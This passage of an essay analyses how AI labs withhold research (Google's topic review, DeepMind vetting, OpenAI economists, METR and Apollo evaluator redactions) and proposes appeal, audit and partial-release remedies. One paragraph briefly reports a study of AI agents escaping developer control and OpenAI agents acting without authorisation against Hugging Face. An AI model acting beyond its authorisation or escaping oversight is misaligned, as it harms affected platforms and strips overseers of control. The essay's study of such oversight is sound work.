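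The penalties could matter more than the review. Scher suggests that they might include prison, and guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The treaty is meant to deter prohibited work, but a researcher with a harmless idea close to the boundary faces the same threat and may well choose another subject. Neither an appeal nor an expiry date could recover that research, because inspectors would never see it.

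## What AI labs withhold, and whether the same pattern appears there

AI companies already hold back research without any treaty or government order. Outsiders know about this mostly from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Those employees saw only their own part of the company, and some had left unhappy, so cases where a reporter read internal documents or a company itself admitted it deserve more weight.

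### Google's review of sensitive topics

One of the best-documented cases, and the oldest, is a review of papers on sensitive topics that Google started in June 2020. Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin described it that December. Google already checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Under the new review, it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list included dozens of topics, among them the oil industry, China, religion, insurance, self-driving vehicles and biases in Google's own services.

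In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation software, which YouTube uses to personalise what people see. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from the real challenges. The draft warned that such systems can promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published paper says they can promote accurate information and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to a Google product.

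In the second paper, the authors softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate. In the third, researchers found that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of how reproducing such material might break copyright and privacy law.

Google published all three papers, so a count of its papers would not have shown that anything was missing. The reviewers had withheld the passages in each that a critic of Google would most have wanted to read. Dave and Dastin don't say whether an author could appeal a requested change. A hundred emails suggest some room for argument, but arguing with the people who asked for the change isn't the same as getting a second review.

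Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company that same month. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on how AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised people. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the paper dwelled on harms without discussing the work under way to address them. If Gebru's account is right, she lost her job for contesting a refusal, and other authors would have noticed. Dave and Dastin couldn't establish whether her paper had gone through the new review.

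The evidence about these papers is strong, because the journalists read internal webpages, emails and drafts, and Mitchell spoke on the record. But it is weak evidence of how common such requests were. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in a year. Three papers would be about 1.5% of that total, but three is only the number the reporters could confirm. Consultation before a project starts may have had a larger effect, by discouraging researchers from taking up such subjects at all.

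### Stricter vetting at Google DeepMind

In 2025, two years after Google merged its main AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that publishing had become harder there. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces the main claims, reports that the lab had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy and held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, look bad compared with other models.

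Having to convince several people works like the hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's model. If three colleagues each approved 90% of safe papers and judged independently, all three would approve only 73% of them. Colleagues tend to share their doubts, so the actual figure would be higher.

The embargo is much milder than a refusal. If the lab in the earlier example embargoed its 184 papers a year for six months instead of withholding them, about 92 would be waiting at any one time, and all of them would come out. It is unclear whether DeepMind releases a paper automatically after six months or requires another approval. If it requires another approval, the embargo would be more like the renewable patent orders.

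joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the same investigation, describes two papers that DeepMind allegedly blocked. One compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and DeepMind may have blocked it to avoid looking combative. A company that only wanted to hide bad news about itself would have published the second. Still, the reported motive in both cases was how Google would look, and neither paper was a shortcut to a dangerous system. DeepMind answered that it follows responsible disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before publication. That would explain a delay but not a permanent block.

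DeepMind also said that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, and that telling researchers early which work they can publish keeps them from wasting effort. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the lab acknowledged a change of policy. The figure is probably accurate, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a lab could publish hundreds of papers on biology and weather while withholding almost everything about how it trains language models.

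The figure doesn't show a trend either. Dean mentioned more than 1,000 projects at Google in 2020, but that number isn't comparable because he was counting projects and the company was organised differently. A useful series would count papers by subject and divide by the number of researchers, because a lab that doubles its staff and publishes the same number of papers has become more secretive.

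Several outlets carried the story, including Sherwood News in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, but they relied on the Financial Times's sources and so add no independent evidence. Accounts from seven scientists and a partial admission by the company are enough to establish that the review became stricter. The commercial motive is very likely, but the claim that two papers were blocked remains an allegation.

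### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people close to the situation, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Gizmodo gives the example of data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

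OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to a Wired report quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). The reply and the accusation could both be true, since a team with a wider scope might well produce more advocacy.

Cunningham's message is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because he wrote it to colleagues who knew the work and could have contradicted him. But it shows only how one economist saw the team.

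OpenAI has since published at least some unwelcome results. In August 2026 it released a report that found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, as Fortune (2026) noted. The report also included a graph showing that OpenAI's total business usage barely grew between October and December 2025. An advocacy arm would probably have left that graph out. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work.

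This weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it. Disappointing sales figures embarrass a company in front of investors, while evidence of lost jobs might bring regulation, so a company could be willing to publish the first but reluctant to publish the second. OpenAI's report also came out eight months after Wired's story, when a second accusation of censorship would have been damaging.

### What outside evaluators may publish

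Since the autumn of 2026, the most informative evidence has come from outside evaluators who examine a lab's models and safety practices. The lab can remove information from the reports they write, but because the evaluators have seen what it removed, they can state publicly how much it mattered.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately been seeking control over those reports, partly because they feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Someone familiar with earlier reviews said that what a lab considers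 vital intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Stan (2026) summarises the companies' answers in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, usually removed secret details, and let reviewers disclose large cuts.

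There are conflicting accounts of the contracts that Reuters saw. Stan writes that one contract lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's account fits better with what happened next.

On 15 October Anthropic gave employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and which Cunningham had joined. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not making everything public. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic couldn't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it could require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic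 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR published its findings three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this material because it was confidential and might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR could describe some of the redactions only vaguely, because a clear description would have revealed the confidential information.

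As METR describes these terms, they work one way for individual passages. Anthropic could remove a passage, and METR could tell readers about the removal but could not restore it.

Anthropic also refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, had written to the company on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

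White's reply mixes commercial and infohazard reasons for secrecy. Anthropic may not have needed to settle which was decisive, since both favored secrecy.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August 2026, shows what readers of a public version can miss. It described the speed-up Anthropic's research got from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

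METR concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, as Anthropic had said. But METR also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but it gave readers less reason to suspect that the company might be at the threshold.

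Redactions have not always mattered this much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated OpenAI agents that had acted without authorisation against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that the investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone after the company commented. The investigators said that, apart from cuts they marked, they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions.

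The heavily redacted study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a subject close to the company's most valuable knowledge. An assessment of that subject probably has to discuss trade secrets, which an account of an agent's misbehaviour can often leave out. This is only a guess about why the redactions differed, because there are so few reports to compare.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say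 so. Mowshowitz was glad of the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The US executive order similarly bans secrecy meant to prevent embarrassment, but few people outside an agency know what the agency has hidden. Apollo would know, and could at least object before agreeing to a redaction.

### Labs and government compared

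The comparison with government is useful for labs only where reviewers face similar pressures. Several of the similarities are documented, but the pressures that might make labs more open than agencies are largely inferred.

| | US government secrets | AI labs | Basis for the claim about labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for leaks | Dismissal or prosecution | OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information | Documented, but the effect on reviewers is inferred |
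| Commercial gain | Not a permitted reason for secrecy | An openly stated reason | Documented in companies' own statements |
| Reputation | Not a permitted reason, though hard to police | Reviewers asked for a positive tone at Google; staff describe similar pressure at DeepMind and OpenAI | Internal documents for Google, mostly unnamed staff for the others |
| Outside requests | Agencies must review a record on request | Anthropic refused a parliamentary committee | Documented in one case |
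| Inspection | ISOO inspects agencies | Evaluators see what the lab agrees to show them | Documented |
| Insiders who object | Few file formal challenges | Scarce researchers can sway company policy | Reported for policy, inferred for papers |
| Useful life of a secret | Often decades | Probably months for many training methods | Inferred |

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports the three dismissals, which OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026. The company said the employees had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. The case didn't involve a reviewer clearing the wrong paper, but a reviewer who has seen colleagues dismissed over sensitive information has some reason to prefer refusing a paper, as officials do. Nobody outside the labs knows whether any of them penalises reviewers for withholding too much.

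Profit creates a pressure that the government model lacks. Suppose again that one wrong release is as bad as R wrong refusals, and that a paper has probability p of being dangerous. Let g be the value to the company of keeping the paper from competitors, where 1 is the value of publishing a safe paper. The company does better by withholding when

p > (1 − g) / (R + 1)

With R at 20 and no commercial gain, the threshold is 5%, as before. If g is one half, it falls to about 2.4%. Once g reaches 1, the company gains from withholding even papers that carry no danger. Its reviewers may still sincerely describe such a refusal as a safety decision, because nearly any useful training method could also help someone dangerous make faster progress.

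Google has reason to put g high. It published the transformer in 2017, and Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that OpenAI built its models on that design. One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Managers who remember the transformer have already seen how a wrong release could hurt Google, but the benefit Google got from two or five years of other people's improvements to its invention is much harder to put into a budget.

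Anyone can ask a lab for a paper, but the lab has no duty to look for it, read it line by line or explain each deletion, as a US agency must. Anthropic answered Byrne in a week, far faster than the agencies whose cases are waiting at ISCAP. But people refused by an agency can appeal to ISCAP, which often disagrees with the agency, while White's letter included no next step for the committee.

METR comes closest to inspecting what AI labs withhold. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned another Anthropic report, did not assess whether the company had been right to leave out non-public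 evidence. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they can't see a paragraph that was never included, just as they can't see a refused paper on a lab's website.

Evaluators also examine risk and safety practices, but none of the terms above assigns them to check which research papers a lab refuses. They are also not fully independent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, and no standards for such work yet existed.

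Researchers may push the other way. According to Curi, the best of them are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies let them speak their minds online. Researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, which few civil servants could do safely.

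This influence does not necessarily get papers published. Curi's examples concern regulation, political donations and safety. DeepMind's tighter review reportedly led some researchers to leave, and ITdaily quotes one who called being unable to publish a "career killer". When such researchers leave, the lab loses talent, but it also loses the people who care most about publishing, and those who remain may complain less. A lab that pays enough can probably replace them with people who mind the restrictions less. That would explain how DeepMind could tighten its review in a market that supposedly favours researchers.

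Rediscovery by rivals should also limit secrecy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues gave a pace of algorithmic progress that cuts the computation needed threefold each year. At that pace, a method that cuts computation by a third equals about four and a half months of ordinary progress. After that time, a competitor that never learns the method could train with as little computation as the lab needed when it hid the paper, although the lab would have improved too. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen in 2024 and most of 2025, which suggests that some secrets now lose their value faster.

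This makes permanent secrecy for ordinary training methods rather pointless, and DeepMind's six-month embargo looks about right. But somebody still has to notice that rivals have caught up and take the trouble to publish a finding that is no longer new. By then its author may have moved to another project or company. A lab could therefore hold back many papers that it no longer needs to keep secret, because publishing old work does little for anyone's career.

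### More withholding, or more overclassification?

The reports show that large labs have tightened control over what they publish, mainly for commercial reasons and sometimes to protect their reputations. Dangerous research comes up much less often in the reports. That may be partly because staff who agree that a paper was dangerous have no reason to contact a journalist.

Tighter withholding is overclassification only if it goes beyond the organisation's own standard. If DeepMind's standard includes protecting Google's lead, then holding back a paper as important as the transformer paper would follow it. The papers that allegedly made Gemini look bad are better candidates, but only if the standard rules out reputation as a reason to withhold, and Google hasn't published a standard detailed enough to tell. OpenAI's terms for Apollo don't allow redacting findings because they are unfavourable,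 so a redaction made for that reason would clearly break the company's own rule.

These cases also don't isolate the effect of an appeal rule. Google added a review in 2020, and DeepMind later added vetting, more approvals and an embargo. Each of these would reduce publication even if authors could appeal every refusal. DeepMind's changes also came after a merger and during a race with OpenAI, so a fall in its output would have several possible causes. No large lab has published its appeal rule, so outsiders can't compare labs that have one-way rules with labs that have two-way rules.

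A lab could study this pattern much better with its own records. For each draft, it would need the date, the first decision, the stated reason, any objection or appeal, and the final result. It would also help to know whether another group later published the same finding. The cleanest comparison would be between decisions made before and after a lab introduced appeals for release, with nothing else changed.

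In the example of 1,000 papers, full use of such appeals cuts the share withheld from 18.4% to 11.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a lab would need about 420 papers under each rule, perhaps a year or two of output for a lab that publishes hundreds a year. If authors appealed only one refusal in ten, the share would fall by less than a percentage point, and the lab would need nearly 50,000 papers under each rule. A study might then find no difference because few authors had appealed.

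Counting successful appeals is much easier and needs no comparison group, but it misses the indirect effects. Reviewers might refuse more freely knowing that someone else can correct them, or more carefully because a colleague may overrule them. To measure these effects, the lab would have to give the same drafts to reviewers working under each rule, without telling them which papers had already caused trouble.

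A study of finished drafts would still miss the papers that researchers never wrote. A lab could confidentially ask its researchers, before and after the change, which projects they had dropped because they expected a refusal. The answers would be rough, and some people would blame the reviewers for projects that were failing anyway. But Google's 2020 rule sent researchers to public relations staff before they began the work, so a study of finished drafts would have missed much of the rule's effect.

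## Counterweights that would suit an AI lab

A lab could change its rules without waiting for such a study, because most possible remedies take few resources and are easy to drop if they go wrong. Many come from people who tried to fix government secrecy. They need some adapting because a lab has fewer papers, its secrets become outdated faster, and it can profit from keeping them.

### An appeal with a higher bar

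The most direct remedy is to let authors appeal a refusal, but to ask more of them than of people who object to a clearance. An objector might only have to show a plausible route to harm, while an author would have to persuade a panel of people who didn't make the first decision that the harm is very unlikely. Each member would apply this higher standard, but the panel could still decide by majority vote, so the most worried member wouldn't get a veto.

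Suppose this appeal frees 50% of the safe papers that the first reviewer refused and 1% of the dangerous ones, compared with 70% and 5% in the earlier example.

| Out of 1,000 papers | Withheld in total | Wrongly withheld | Dangerous papers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way appeals only | 184 | 138 | 4 |
| With a release appeal, higher bar | 136 | 90 | 4.4 |
| With a release appeal, lower bar | 115 | 71 | 6 |

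The higher bar keeps back 19 more safe papers and 1.6 more dangerous ones than the lower bar, or about 12 safe papers for each dangerous one. A lab that thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal should choose the higher bar, and a lab that thinks it is ten times as bad should choose the lower. Refusing every appeal makes sense only if a wrong release is more than about 119 times as bad.

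The 1% is slightly optimistic. If reviewers' doubts about safe and dangerous papers follow two bell curves of equal width, a panel that could release 70% of safe papers and 5% of dangerous ones would still release about 1.5% of the dangerous ones after tightening its standard to pass only half of the safe ones. The break-even ratio is then about 79, still far above 20.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues draw on biology, computer security and nuclear technology to recommend publication rules for AI labs. They favour caution and propose a review board of safety and security staff, but they also suggest letting authors appeal for publication if they can show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

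The main drawback is the time reviewers would spend. If three people each spend half a day on a case, 135 appeals take about 200 working days, nearly a year's work for one person. Wasil and colleagues would let board members decline some papers after reading the abstract and would give them about two weeks for the rest. ISCAP's queue shows why a deadline matters. If a lab's panel misses its deadline, the case should go to a named executive, who has to sign the refusal or release the paper.

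### Reasons on paper

Authors can't answer an objection that nobody has written down. US officials who classify information don't have to write down what damage its disclosure would do. Goitein and Shapiro proposed requiring them to explain this on a short electronic form, where they would also name the category that applies, set a release date, and certify that they aren't classifying the information to hide a mistake or an embarrassment. In an emergency, officials could put off the explanation for ten days, but the information would lose its classification if they then failed to provide it.

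Goitein and Shapiro expected that someone who classifies out of habit would usually drop the classification when asked for a reason. They accepted that others would write stock answers, and relied on audits to catch vague answers.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a template that suits a lab better. It covers who could misuse the work and how, how likely and how bad the harm is, whether cuts or limited access would reduce it, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider the decision. A reviewer who has to fill this in may find that the harm is smaller than it seemed. The author can also dispute specific answers. For example, if the reviewer writes that the method would speed up training, the author can reply that it saves only one per cent.

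Authors could also fill in a questionnaire before any major release. Wasil and colleagues suggest one that covers possible misuse, the effect on competition between labs, and alternatives to full publication, but they warn that people may treat it as a formality or use it to justify what they had already decided.

A precise description of a danger can itself be dangerous, so a lab has to protect the forms as carefully as the papers. Outsiders can still get an outline. For example, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its assessment, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

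Written reasons also let an institution reverse decisions that were copied from earlier ones. Under Goitein and Shapiro's plan, the form giving the reasons would stay attached to the document, so an agency that declassified a source could find everything that relied on it. Similarly, a lab that no longer considers a topic dangerous could find every paper it had refused for that reason.

The order in force still doesn't require the written description, so the government has no results from it, but it has some experience of shortening its lists of secrets. In 1995 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had her department revise its classification guides, which led it to publish the complete list of American nuclear tests. *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014) reports that agencies finished reviewing 3,103 guides in 2012 and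 cancelled or merged 869 of them, though merging guides doesn't release anything by itself. Original classification decisions fell by 20% the next year, and ISOO gave the review part of the credit.

### Deciding on danger and money separately

Safety reviewers should judge whether a paper is dangerous without hearing what it is worth to the company. A named business manager can then decide whether to hold it for a fixed period for commercial reasons. Separating the two decisions stops a lab from presenting a commercial refusal as a safety decision, and lets the author know which kind of argument to make. A reviewer who isn't sure which reason applies can ask whether the lab would still withhold the paper if it had nothing to sell.

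Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as separate grounds for redacting its risk reports. The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, though it expects many justifications to be very general. A stated reason can still cover two grounds at once, as Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment did.

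The US ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition has been hard to enforce. A lab can instead let managers keep commercial secrets as long as they label them as commercial, which gives them less reason to lie. Some managers would still prefer the safety label because it sounds better and lasts longer. The lab should not accept reputation as a reason for secrecy.

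A labelled secret still costs nothing to the manager who asks for it. Lin argued that agencies overclassify partly because secrecy is free, and people overuse free things. He proposed a price for each classified document:

C = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …

Here W is the number of words at each level of secrecy and C is the price per word at that level. In his example, a document has 450 secret words at a price of 5 and 200 top-secret words at a price of 50, so it costs 2,250 + 10,000 = 12,250. Its 4,000 unclassified words cost nothing. Each office would get a yearly budget for secrecy and could spend some or all of what it saved on other work. It could also earn credits by declassifying old documents. Because a whole paragraph takes the level of its most secret sentence, writers would also have a reason to put that sentence in a separate short paragraph.

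Counting words makes little sense for research papers, whose most dangerous part may be a single number. A lab could charge per paper and per month instead. In the earlier formula, a company with a commercial gain g from secrecy withholds a paper when the probability of danger is above (1 − g)/(R + 1). If the manager has to pay a charge k, the threshold becomes

p > (1 − g + k) / (R + 1)

With R at 20 and g at one half, the threshold was 2.4%. A charge of one half raises it to about 5%, the same as if the lab had no commercial interest.

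The charge should apply only to commercial secrecy, because a safety reviewer near the end of a budget might clear something dangerous to save money. The offices in Lin's scheme could, however, move funds or ask for more in an emergency. A rich product team could still pay to keep its research secret. Since the money stays inside the company, the charge works only if managers care about their own budgets, which they usually do.

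### An expiry date and a different person to renew it

Every refusal to publish could expire after a year unless someone other than the first reviewer renews it with a new written reason. This would help authors who never appealed, and it would allow publication of papers that were once dangerous but no longer are. It would also make the lab do some work to keep a paper secret, because someone would have to reread it.

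With the higher-bar appeal, the lab in the example wrongly withholds 90 papers a year. Without expiry dates, it would be holding about 900 of them after ten years. If each yearly review freed half of those still withheld, about 90 would remain after the latest review.

Yearly review also creates repeated chances to release a dangerous paper by mistake. The lab adds about 46 such papers a year. If each review mistakenly released 1% of them, the tenth year's reviews would release about four, roughly as many as the rest of the system releases in a year. The true number should be lower, because reviewers would tend to agree with one another and other groups would have published many of the old results by then. A lab could still lower the risk by giving a paper a longer term after its second renewal.

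Some research should stay secret until a particular event happens, instead of until a fixed date. Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as an anagram, which proved that he had it first without revealing it. Wasil and colleagues propose a modern version called *responsive release*, in which researchers store a finished paper in an encrypted archive, with a timestamp and a short statement of why they didn't publish it. The paper is released if another team publishes much the same finding. If nobody does within a set time, the researchers may publish it anyway.

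This suits a fast-moving field, where a secret training method can lose its value within months. The paper acknowledges that the first team would have to share the credit and that somebody would have to judge whether two findings are similar enough. The lab would also have to pay somebody to watch the literature.

Time limits have worked less well in government. US agencies turned their 25-year declassification deadline into a page-by-page review. The defence agencies that request patent secrecy orders also renew nearly all of them, so a lab should have someone other than the requester decide on renewals.

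### Rereading a random sample

Appeals cover only the decisions that authors contest, so to learn how often its reviewers are wrong, a lab has to reread a random sample of withheld papers.

The example lab stops 184 papers, of which 138, or 75%, are safe. If it rereads 37 of the stopped papers, a fifth, it can estimate the safe share to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to tell a lab with a serious problem from one without, but not to detect a slight improvement from one year to the next. To estimate the share to within five points, the lab would have to reread about 113 papers.

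The second reader shouldn't know which papers the lab refused. The organiser can mix in cleared but unreleased papers, since a reader would recognise published ones. The reader should also apply the ordinary standard, not the stricter one used for appeals. A reader who was as accurate as the first reviewer and made independent mistakes would then clear about 73% of the refused papers, close to the 75% that should have been cleared. Under the appeals standard, a reader would clear only 38%, and the lab would wrongly conclude that most of its refusals were right.

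The sample can also lead to releases if the lab sends the appeal panel the sampled papers that look safe. If authors appeal only one refusal in ten, appeals lead to the release of about five safe papers, and the sample leads to the release of about 14. Reading the sample takes around 19 working days at half a day a paper.

Goitein and Shapiro also wanted audits, but theirs were meant to change behaviour as well as measure it. Each agency's inspector general would read 20 to 30 documents classified by each official chosen for audit. If more than a quarter were wrongly classified, the inspector would audit that official again after six months. Continued failure would lead to training, then a bad report on file, and eventually the loss of the power to classify. They chose inspectors general because agencies' self-inspections had lacked support from senior managers.

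The one-quarter limit would not work in the example lab, where 70% of the first reviewers' refusals are wrong because dangerous papers are rare. To stay under the limit, a reviewer could refuse no more than about 1.4% of the safe papers. A lab that fears wrong releases should expect many of its refusals to be mistaken, so comparing its reviewers with one another is fairer than punishing them for exceeding a fixed limit.

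### Publishing part of a paper

Reviewers could also have to consider, before they refuse a whole paper, whether a smaller restriction would do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out a ladder with four levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data and results come out, as far as the law allows |
| Public with redactions | The authors remove the dangerous details and log why |
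| Controlled access | Vetted outsiders see the sensitive material under agreed terms |
| Delayed release | The authors announce the work and the reason for waiting, and release it later |

An AI lab could publish the evidence for a claim while withholding the details that would enable misuse. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side effects but keep the manufacturing process secret.

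Appeals help only papers that reviewers were wrong to refuse, but the ladder can also help papers they were right to refuse. If a quarter of the lab's 46 dangerous papers could be published with a section removed, readers would get about 11 papers that no sensible appeal would have released.

The ladder covers both danger and commercial confidentiality, so the two are easy to confuse. The template helps because a manager who only wants to protect sales will struggle to say who might misuse the work.

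Removing parts of a paper takes longer than refusing it. Every vetted reader could also leak the paper, so the list of readers should be short.
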